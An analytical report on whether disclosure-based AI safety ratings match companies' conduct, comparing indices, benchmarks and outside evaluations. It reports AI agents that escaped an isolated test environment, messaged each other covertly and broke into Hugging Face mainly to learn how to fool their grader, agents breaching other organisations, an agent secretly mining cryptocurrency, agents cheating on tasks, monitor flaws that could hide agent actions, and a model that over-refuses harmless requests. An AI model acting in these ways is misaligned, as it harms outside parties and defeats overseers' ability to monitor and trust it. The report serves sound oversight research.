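In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they left each other messages inside OpenAI's systems, found a way onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. Outside investigators reported that 1,200 agents sent about 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

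OpenAI's account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes two safeguards that didn't stop the agents. One was an isolated environment, which OpenAI had tested, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown software flaws. The other was monitoring, which OpenAI wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

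OpenAI's March statement was probably still accurate, since a hacking evaluation is hardly a "standard internal deployment". OpenAI didn't specify what its monitoring covered until August, when it listed many of its large training runs and a "significant majority" of its internal coding agents' work. A grader could have found the gap in coverage in spring only by asking which runs weren't monitored.

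OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is harder to reconcile with what happened. In the card, dated 9 July, one day after the agents had got back onto the internet, OpenAI wrote that its top model, Sol, had been unable in testing to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Within days, Sol agents were taking part in an attack on a real company.

This doesn't make the card false. A different model led the attack. The Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI might not count Hugging Face as a hardened target, and it calls its test results a lower bound on what the models can do. The ExploitGym agents also pooled their work, and those that did most of the damage used an enormous amount of computation.

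In the card, OpenAI warned that Sol was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to do things the user hadn't asked for, though it rarely did so, and that it reasoned about how it would be graded, particularly on impossible coding tasks. On ExploitGym, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Much of the agents' reasoning was about how to satisfy the grading software. A very careful reader of the card could have expected impossible tasks to cause trouble, but could not have predicted a break-in at another company.

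The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Companies write system cards for models they release, so a grader who relies on system cards may never hear of a model like this one, however dangerous it is.

### How OpenAI's account changed

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the hack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

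In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks run in "a highly isolated environment". Five weeks later, it disclosed that an agent in a training run had first got onto the internet on 26 May, through the same internal service the agents used in July. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI had called its first findings preliminary and later corrected them, but anyone who graded the company on the July statement would have thought the isolation had failed once, against a new kind of attack.

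The explanation for the attack also changed. OpenAI first wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Outside investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and had attacked mainly to learn how the grading software worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI agreed in its August post that most of the agents already had the right answer.

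OpenAI accepts part of the blame for the delay. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post the same day it wrote "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, concluding that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The independent account is narrower than OpenAI's. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so readers have to rely on OpenAI for what its staff did about the warnings in May. Forlini adds that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents and didn't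 respond when asked about them.

FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, eight days after an agent first got onto the internet. At least one team at OpenAI had seen warning signs by then, but the public heard about them only in August.

### Breaches at Anthropic and an Australian agency's files

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, and on 31 August it described its failings. Reading about Anthropic's testing methods would hardly have helped a grader here, because a company can accurately describe how it plans to set up its tests and still set one up wrongly.

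Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the index that FLI published the same month, and OpenAI led the Risk Assessment domain because of its broad set of tests. None of the six indicators in that domain covers whether the tests themselves could harm outsiders. The closest indicator, in the Existential Safety domain, covers how companies monitor and control models they use internally. A company that runs more hacking tests can therefore get a better grade while creating more opportunities for an accident.

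OpenAI learned in August of the third breach, in which an agent had opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later.

OpenAI's earlier statements on reporting were too vague for anyone to say it broke them. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that its models had used exposed login details on a few other services and that it would "continue to notify service owners directly", but it gave no deadline. In a post a month later, it was much more precise about its own staff. When they get one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The post sets no time limit for telling outsiders that an agent has opened their files. A grader could have noticed that this deadline was missing but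 could not have noticed the incident itself.

### Promises that companies may have broken

The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex depends on the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI released this coding model on 5 February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The framework commits OpenAI to putting safeguards in place before it releases a High model (Fortune, 2026).

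Within five days of the model's release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped some of the safeguards it had published. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards in question were those against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research, or hides what it can do. The group claimed that the release violated SB 53, a California law that forbids misleading statements about compliance.

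OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and said that it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model, where it wrote that the extra safeguards are needed only under certain conditions. (The report in question is OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026).)

OpenAI may well have meant this from the start, but readers of the framework learned it only after the model was released, and under this interpretation OpenAI had done enough. If a company can decide what an ambiguous promise means when the time comes to keep it, the promise doesn't constrain the company much. A grader could have noticed the ambiguity beforehand and compared the framework with the system card afterwards, but neither document can show what OpenAI originally intended.

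The Midas Project made a similar complaint after the Hugging Face attack. Its founder, Tyler Johnson, told Fortune (2026) in July that, on a plain reading of the framework, the models had reached its Critical level. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode agreed and pointed out that the framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. Neither is a neutral observer, and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, is one of FLI's seven reviewers. But their argument deserves an answer, because the agents had found unknown flaws in a real company's systems and used them without human help. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it would take the matter to two of its safety committees once its review was finished. The framework leaves the decision to OpenAI, so outsiders can't establish that the models were Critical.

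A year after the first AI companies made promises to the White House in July 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch found several shortfalls, which Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* describes. OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, although the promises covered them. The bounties of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman thought that even such bounties arguably complied, because the promise was so vague.

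Microsoft and Meta also didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention. A Meta spokesperson said the company tested instead for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying. That is a partial substitute at best, and Meta explained it only when a journalist asked.

Readers could see all of this from the companies' published rules and reports, or from what was missing in them, but they could not see how quickly OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through the tests in a week and, in a whistleblower's words, planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI had promised to test its models before releasing them, and it did test this one. A grader who looked for published test results would have given it credit.

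### Whistleblowing policies and records

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) found in July 2026 that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with the companies' policies. The clearest case was Meta's enforcement of its non-disparagement agreement. FLI also lists retaliation complaints and dissent over military contracts at Google DeepMind, the alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI, and retaliation at Alibaba against someone who reported a sexual assault.

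These examples vary a lot in strength. A complaint of retaliation is one side's account. Employees who object to military contracts may be free to do so, and their dissent could even be a sign that they feel safe to speak. Retaliation against a person who reported an assault is much more serious, and FLI describes that case as documented.

Alibaba also doesn't quite belong on the list, because outsiders can't say it departed from a policy they have never seen. In the same report, FLI names only four companies that have published a whistleblowing policy or shared details of one or of similar arrangements. Alibaba isn't among them, and FLI recommends that it establish and publicise a policy. Its case therefore involves both bad conduct and a missing document.

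A grader who read only the policies would have missed all this, because a policy doesn't show whether managers follow it. FLI's separate indicator for track records is probably the part of the index best designed to catch gaps between documents and practice, but it works only where a complaint has become public.

### Pledges rewritten before they applied

Four companies changed their pledges to pause before they had to act on them, so they didn't break them, but the changes differed in degree. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own.

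Graders who work from published documents are well placed to catch such changes. One of FLI's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The argument for the new wording is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if leading companies in several countries stop together. The argument against pausing alone has some merit, but it applied equally when the companies made the original pledges they got credit for.

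A company can also act more cautiously than a grader would expect from reading only its published framework. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and put its largest planned training run on hold, without waiting for its competitors. However, the public knows about this pause mainly from OpenAI, and it came after an accident rather than when a test result crossed a threshold.

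### Documents that never appeared

When FLI graded Z.ai and Mistral, neither had published the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit. The other kinds of gap are also harder to detect when companies don't publish such documents. DeepSeek got an F from FLI but does not appear in the table of cases, because it has made hardly any promises that critics could compare with its conduct. OpenAI, which got the second-highest grade, appears in six of the eight rows.

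### Why nobody can calculate a rate

We can't calculate how often companies' practice has differed from what they published, because we don't know how many times it differed or how many times it could have.

If a share *p* of all gaps becomes public, eight known cases would mean there are about 8/*p* in total, which is ten if *p* is 80% and 160 if it is 5%. No company publishes anything that would let outsiders estimate *p*. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, so the ones that made headlines are a small part of the total. However, not every such incident contradicts something a company published.

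The known cases are also not a random sample. A break-in has a victim who may notice it, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI realised what its agents had done. If a company quietly skips a safety test, the public is unlikely to hear about it unless an employee talks. Skipped tests could therefore be far more common than break-ins and still rarely appear on a list like this one.

The second number is just as hard to determine. A framework can contain dozens of promises, many of which apply only if a model becomes dangerous enough. It isn't clear whether a promise that has never applied should count as kept, or how to count a single failure that involved 700 agents over several days.

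Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because they depend on how much each company discloses. Suppose two companies each had ten incidents. One investigates thoroughly and publishes eight of them. The other doesn't investigate, and one of its incidents leaks. On a simple count, the more open company looks eight times as bad. OpenAI's six rows may partly reflect worse conduct, but they also reflect how much it publishes and how closely journalists follow it.

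Graders can reduce this penalty by judging how a company responded to an incident. FLI's indicator on major safety incidents covers the response as well as the harm, and its reviewers said Alibaba had "properly addressed" a case in which its AI acted without permission. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. If every company kept a log under the same rules, incident counts would be more comparable across companies.

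Even then, a change in the number of reported incidents may not show whether models are behaving better or worse. METR wrote in June that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI may report more incidents next year simply because it now requires monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

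## Do ratings based on disclosure agree with each other and with measured results?

The ratings mostly agree that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are ahead, but they agree much less about the order of the other companies. Readers can also compare the ratings with the results of outside tests, though incident counts can't show whether the ratings are right.

### Two ratings of the same eight companies

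Eight companies appear in both the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and the July 2026 index of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and the table ranks them against each other. The first column of ranks follows the order in which Wan and colleagues list the companies, which seems to be by transparency score.

| Company | Rank in the transparency index | Rank in FLI's index | Difference |
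|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| xAI | 8 | 6 | 2 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The squared differences in rank add up to 18, so for eight companies the correlation is 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63), or 0.79. Two unrelated rankings would agree this closely once or twice in a hundred tries.

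Most of this agreement is about the three leaders. Among the other five companies, the correlation is only 0.2, which could easily be chance.

The seven months between the two ratings don't seem to matter much. For the seven companies that also have December scores from FLI, the correlation is 0.71 with the December scores and 0.75 with the July scores.

DeepSeek has the largest difference, probably because it releases its model weights. The transparency index has many indicators on how a company built its model, and Stanford CRFM found that developers of open models outscored the others in every part of the index. Google, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. FLI asks much more about safety policies, tests and governance, and it gave DeepSeek an F in four of its six domains.

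FLI also has an indicator for whether outsiders can strip a model of its safeguards by training it further. Anyone can do this to DeepSeek's V4, because the weights are public and have no protection against tampering. So the same decision can help DeepSeek in one rating and hurt it in the other. (It isn't purely a disadvantage with FLI, whose privacy indicator considers whether users can run a model on their own machines.)

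xAI does better with FLI because it has published some test results and, unlike DeepSeek and Mistral, a safety framework.

Some companies with different ranks also have nearly equal scores. DeepSeek has 32 points in the transparency index, and Meta has 31 or 32, based on the group averages that Wan and colleagues report. Fourth and fifth place are therefore at most a point apart.

The two groups didn't always assess the same kind of model either. Wan and colleagues count Meta and Alibaba as open developers, but FLI graded Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, whose weights are not public. They count Mistral as a closed developer, but FLI graded a Mistral model with public weights. Some of the differences in ratings may therefore reflect a new product rather than a disagreement between graders.

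### What this agreement can show

FLI probably didn't copy the transparency index's scores, since it mentions only the 2023 and 2024 editions and doesn't list them among the work it incorporated. But both groups read documents from the same companies. If a company tested its models very well and published nothing, both would rank it too low, and their agreement would make the mistake look more credible.

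Both ratings may also reward cooperation, since the companies that took part in each scored higher on average than those that did not. Google, Meta and OpenAI filed their own transparency reports and returned FLI's 2026 survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did neither. Anthropic was the only company to do just one, returning the survey but leaving its transparency report to the researchers.

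The transparency index correlates slightly less with FLI's Information Sharing domain (0.75) than with FLI's overall score (0.79). If the two indices agreed because both measure openness, the correlation with Information Sharing should be higher. But measures of openness can cover very different information. Only two of the domain's ten indicators cover technical details of the models, while five cover voluntary cooperation, such as signing pledges.

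The comparison also leaves out IBM, the most transparent company, because FLI doesn't rate it. So these two indices can't show whether a company that disclosed almost everything would also get a good safety grade.

### Sharing and harms in FLI's index

FLI's own grades allow a comparison between disclosure and something closer to practice. The Current Harms grade relies largely on outside benchmarks and reported incidents, while the Information Sharing grade covers what companies say and sign.

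| Company | Information Sharing | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | C- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | D- |
| Mistral | D- | F |

The correlation is 0.82 if companies with the same grade get the same rank. Taken at face value, this supports ratings based on disclosure, because the companies that disclose more also seem to do less harm.

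However, the figure is unstable. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) give a correlation of only 0.52 across eight companies. Much of the difference comes from xAI, which then had a C for sharing and an F for harms. If its sharing grade had already been the D it got in July, the December correlation would have been 0.76. The correlation depends too much on one company's sharing grade to support a strong conclusion.

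The three leaders again account for most of the agreement. Among the other six companies, the July correlation is 0.32. Each domain has only five different grades for nine companies, so many companies tie, and changing one grade by one step can move a company past several others.

The grades aren't independent of each other either, because the same panel assigned them and FLI gave every reviewer the full set of grading sheets. A reviewer impressed by Anthropic's openness might have judged its incidents more kindly, or might have expected the company to do well because it usually does.

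Some of the evidence on harms also comes from disclosure. For example, Alibaba's researchers disclosed in their own paper that the company's ROME agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training. FLI's reviewers gave Alibaba credit for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. If Alibaba had not disclosed the incident, it would have lost this credit but might have had no incident on its record.

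FLI's sheet on incidents contains a survey answer under Alibaba's name, although Alibaba didn't return the survey. The answer lists the five emergency measures that Z.ai ticked, so FLI almost certainly put Z.ai's answer under the wrong company. Reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's unverified claims.

Meta's and Alibaba's ratings for sharing differ markedly from their ratings for harms. Meta is fourth for sharing but tied for sixth on harms, where it has no benchmark results and reviewers held its record on children's safety against it. Alibaba got a D for sharing because it publishes neither its system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) nor a description of how its models should behave. But its model had the best score on HELM Safety, one of the four benchmarks, and the company is tied for fourth on harms. Z.ai has the same two grades as Alibaba.

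### Comparing disclosure with the raw test scores

The benchmark scores avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the reviewers' opinions. The table shows how well the July grades for Information Sharing match each benchmark. It covers eight companies because Meta has no scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score | Correlation with Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Resistance to harmful requests, and discrimination | Alibaba | 0.68 |
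| AIR-Bench | Refusal of requests that break regulations or company policies | Z.ai | 0.38 |
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, privacy, fairness and other traits | Anthropic | 0.64 |
| Center for AI Safety benchmarks | Lying under pressure, resistance to misuse, overconfidence and other traits | Anthropic | 0.78 |

All four correlations are positive but lower than 0.82, and they average 0.62. So companies that disclose more tend to have models that score better, but the relationship is much stronger on some tests than others.

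A company's sharing grade predicts its rank on a safety benchmark almost as well as another safety benchmark does. Across the six possible pairs of benchmarks, the correlations range from 0.47 to 0.77, with an average of 0.67. This could mean that sharing grades are a decent guide to safety, or that none of these benchmarks measures safety well enough to settle the question.

HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, both from Stanford, agree the least. AIR-Bench rewards a model for refusing, and Z.ai's model got the top score of 0.94. The same model scored 0.46, the lowest of the eight, on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness, so it probably refuses many harmless requests too. Whether that makes it safer or just less useful depends on what the grader wants to measure.

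There are also errors in FLI's benchmark tables. Google's Gemini scored 0.00 on the discrimination test in HELM Safety, but its average of 0.87 covers only the other four tests. A zero on a multiple-choice test looks more like a technical failure than a real result, so leaving it out may be right. Including it would lower Gemini's average to 0.70 and the correlation between HELM Safety and sharing from 0.68 to 0.46. On AIR-Bench, Gemini's average of 0.77 is lower than its score in each of the four categories, so it cannot be the average of those scores.

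A company's results can also vary a lot between its models. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has newer results, including a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, an older and smaller Google model, cheated in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

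OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in this test, which fits FLI's ranking. But two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. To give Google a single measured result, a grader would have to choose which model and which danger to count.

### What research on sustainability ratings found

Researchers have studied the same questions for longer in corporate sustainability, where agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies and found correlations between pairs of agencies ranging from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54.

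The 0.79 correlation comes from two ratings of eight AI companies, three of which are far ahead of the others. A few obvious leaders can produce a high correlation even if the graders disagree about the remaining companies, so the figure doesn't show that graders of AI companies agree better than other graders do.

Berg and colleagues traced 56% of the disagreement to differences in how agencies measured the same topic, 38% to which topics they covered, and 6% to how much weight they gave each topic.

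Graders of AI companies differ in the same ways. DeepSeek's rank depends on whether a grader covers training data and computing power, and on whether it treats releasing model weights as openness or as a hazard. How much each domain counts toward the overall grade seems to matter little here too. If FLI counted each domain in proportion to its number of indicators instead of equally, the only change in the order of the nine companies would be Alibaba passing Z.ai, which is barely ahead now.

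Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave on specific topics. A reviewer could similarly score a company too generously because of its good reputation, which is a good reason to distrust FLI's correlation of 0.82. FLI could test for this by having separate reviewers grade the two domains and by hiding the companies' names on the benchmark tables. Hiding a company's identity in incident reports would be much harder, since most reviewers would recognise the cases.

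In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that more ESG disclosure led to more disagreement between rating agencies. The agencies also disagreed more about outcomes than about policies, and disclosure seemed to increase disagreement about outcomes more than it did about policies.

This may partly carry over to AI. If every grader gives a zero for undisclosed information, they will all agree about a company that publishes nothing, even though they know nothing about it. If the company publishes a two-hundred-page system card, they can disagree about how to interpret it. Close agreement about Mistral would therefore be weaker evidence than the same agreement about Anthropic.

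But no one has properly tested the finding on AI companies, and FLI's experience suggests the opposite. Its reviewers disagreed about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral because there was so little evidence. FLI would need to publish the spread of its reviewers' grades before anyone could check whether they disagree more about companies that disclose a lot or companies that disclose little.

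Studies that compare disclosure with environmental results have had mixed findings. *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) scored the voluntary disclosures of 191 American companies in five heavily polluting industries and compared the scores with data on toxic waste. Cleaner companies disclosed more, as the economists' argument about silence would predict.

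*Measuring Corporate Environmental Performance* (Delmas and Blass, 2010) is less reassuring. It found that among 15 chemical companies, those with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to release more toxic chemicals and comply less with the law. Heavy polluters may report more because they are under more pressure to explain themselves. The small sample makes this weaker evidence than Clarkson and colleagues' study, but FLI rates even fewer companies.

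We can't tell from either result which way the relationship goes for AI companies. The method would be more useful than the findings, but it needs an outcome that researchers can measure without relying on voluntary disclosure. American factories have to report their toxic releases in pounds, whether or not their owners publish a sustainability report. AI companies have no agreed equivalent. Different benchmarks rank them in different orders, and incident counts favour obscure companies.

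Even a complete and accurate record of past harm would be little help in assessing the catastrophic risks that many of FLI's indicators cover. As long as no such catastrophe has happened, a company with an excellent prevention plan has the same record as a company with no plan.

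## What evidence can graders use that companies do not control?

A grader needs evidence from inside companies to tell one with an excellent prevention plan from one with no plan, and the companies shouldn't choose that evidence. Graders can test released models without special access, but these tests show little of what happens inside the company. All other evidence depends on a company's permission, an employee's willingness to talk, or a law.

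### Tests of released models

Anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the result. In its 2026 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), OpenAI confirmed that evaluators don't need its approval to publish independent tests of released models. Companies have less control over this kind of testing than any other, and it includes FLI's four benchmarks.

Such tests are best at disproving claims. If a company states in a model card that its model refuses to help with nerve agents, one documented case of it helping shows that the refusals sometimes fail. It is much harder to show that they hold. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts to get past the refusals and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. (At that rate *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.) After 1,000 failed attempts, as many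 as 0.3% of further attempts might work.

Even that assumes real users try the same things as the tester. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working together, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in the same article that results get less reliable as testers move from a single model to several cooperating agents.

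Testers also learn almost nothing about a company's procedures from a released model. They can't see whether the company ran its own tests before the release, who could have stopped the release, or how well the company guards the weights. They can't test models that only employees use.

### Testing before release

Companies let some outsiders test models before public release. The testers include government bodies, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private groups such as SecureBio and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the two governments as voluntary, so even government testers have access because the company agreed to it.

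FLI's survey asked on what terms the testers work. The table shows the answers of the four companies that had commissioned outside tests.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Free use of the model for testing; only METR, CAISI and UK AISI listed as having no financial ties | Pays its testers | No answer | No answer |
| Deepest access | A version without the usual refusals | Safety filters switched off for the topic tested | No answer | A version without the usual refusals |
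| Longest test | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | No answer | No answer |
| How findings come out | Several ways, but pre-release findings need OpenAI's approval | Google DeepMind's own summary | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review; Anthropic also summarises | No answer |
| Final say over the model card | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Not stated | No answer |

These tests can establish things that tests of a released model can't. A version without refusals shows what the model can do, which matters most if someone later gets around the safeguards. UK AISI also received prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and its policy on biological content, none of which are public. These let its testers look for weaknesses much more efficiently than an ordinary user could.

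However, the testers see a model for a few weeks and can't tell what the company does with their findings. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also cap the number of queries testers can make. When a tester hasn't evaluated a model, it doesn't always mean the company refused access. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but, partly because it lacked the capacity, chose not to evaluate the model directly.

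Google DeepMind says that it checks its testers' independence and that their pay never depends on their conclusions. This rules out the crudest kind of influence, but a tester may still worry that a harsh report could lose it the next contract, and a grader can't measure how much that worry affects the findings.

The company's final say over the card is a bigger problem for graders, because they mostly learn about these tests from the card. A company could publish only the reassuring parts of a tester's report without writing anything false. OpenAI says that it agrees excerpts with the testers and checks the accuracy of its summaries with them. It also points to a case in which METR published its own report and wrote that OpenAI's review hadn't changed the report's conclusions or tone. A statement like this is strong evidence for a grader because it comes from the tester, who would have had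 reason to complain if the company had interfered.

Government testers don't need a company's money, but readers may learn even less from them. According to OpenAI, CAISI and UK AISI prefer to keep some of their full findings private. A grader may therefore know that the most independent tester examined a model but not know what the tester found.

Outside testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a company that can see them could train its next model on them. Google DeepMind answered that it doesn't log what outside testers type, which they would have to take on trust. A pilot by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies, goes further. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

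### Reviewers inside the company

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

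OpenAI's description of this monitoring to FLI may have been accurate, but only someone who could study the system was likely to find out how an agent might evade it. A grader could use this finding directly in FLI's indicator for internal monitoring.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public saw only a small part of it. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and they weren't allowed to disclose on their own what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes, so the evidence for them is still OpenAI's own statement.

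METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR interviews with its researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

A grader could compare this evidence with a company's published policy. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that, on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Without the inside data, outsiders would have had to rely on Anthropic to say whether it had reached the published threshold.

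But METR also wrote that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious reason, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted text it covers.

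### What followed the pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Even if Accenture does excellent work, a favourable report from it is weaker evidence than the same report from METR, because Accenture could lose much more than one evaluation contract by embarrassing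 Anthropic. Anthropic says it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after possible redactions |
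| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms not spelled out in the announcement's summary of the work |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models only, after possible redactions |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

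Of the four, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has described its terms in particular detail. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, so its report can't come out before 2027. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

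Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This gap matters because an unreleased prototype led the attack on Hugging Face. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will learn things that graders can't. Graders will have to judge from outside whether the committee acts on them.

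Apollo Research's team of six will be embedded at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Before Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee, it needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may say so.

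These rights are better than the terms of the summer's monitoring review. Graders can learn something from a statement such as "OpenAI declined to confirm what employees told us about this," even if the underlying fact is not disclosed.

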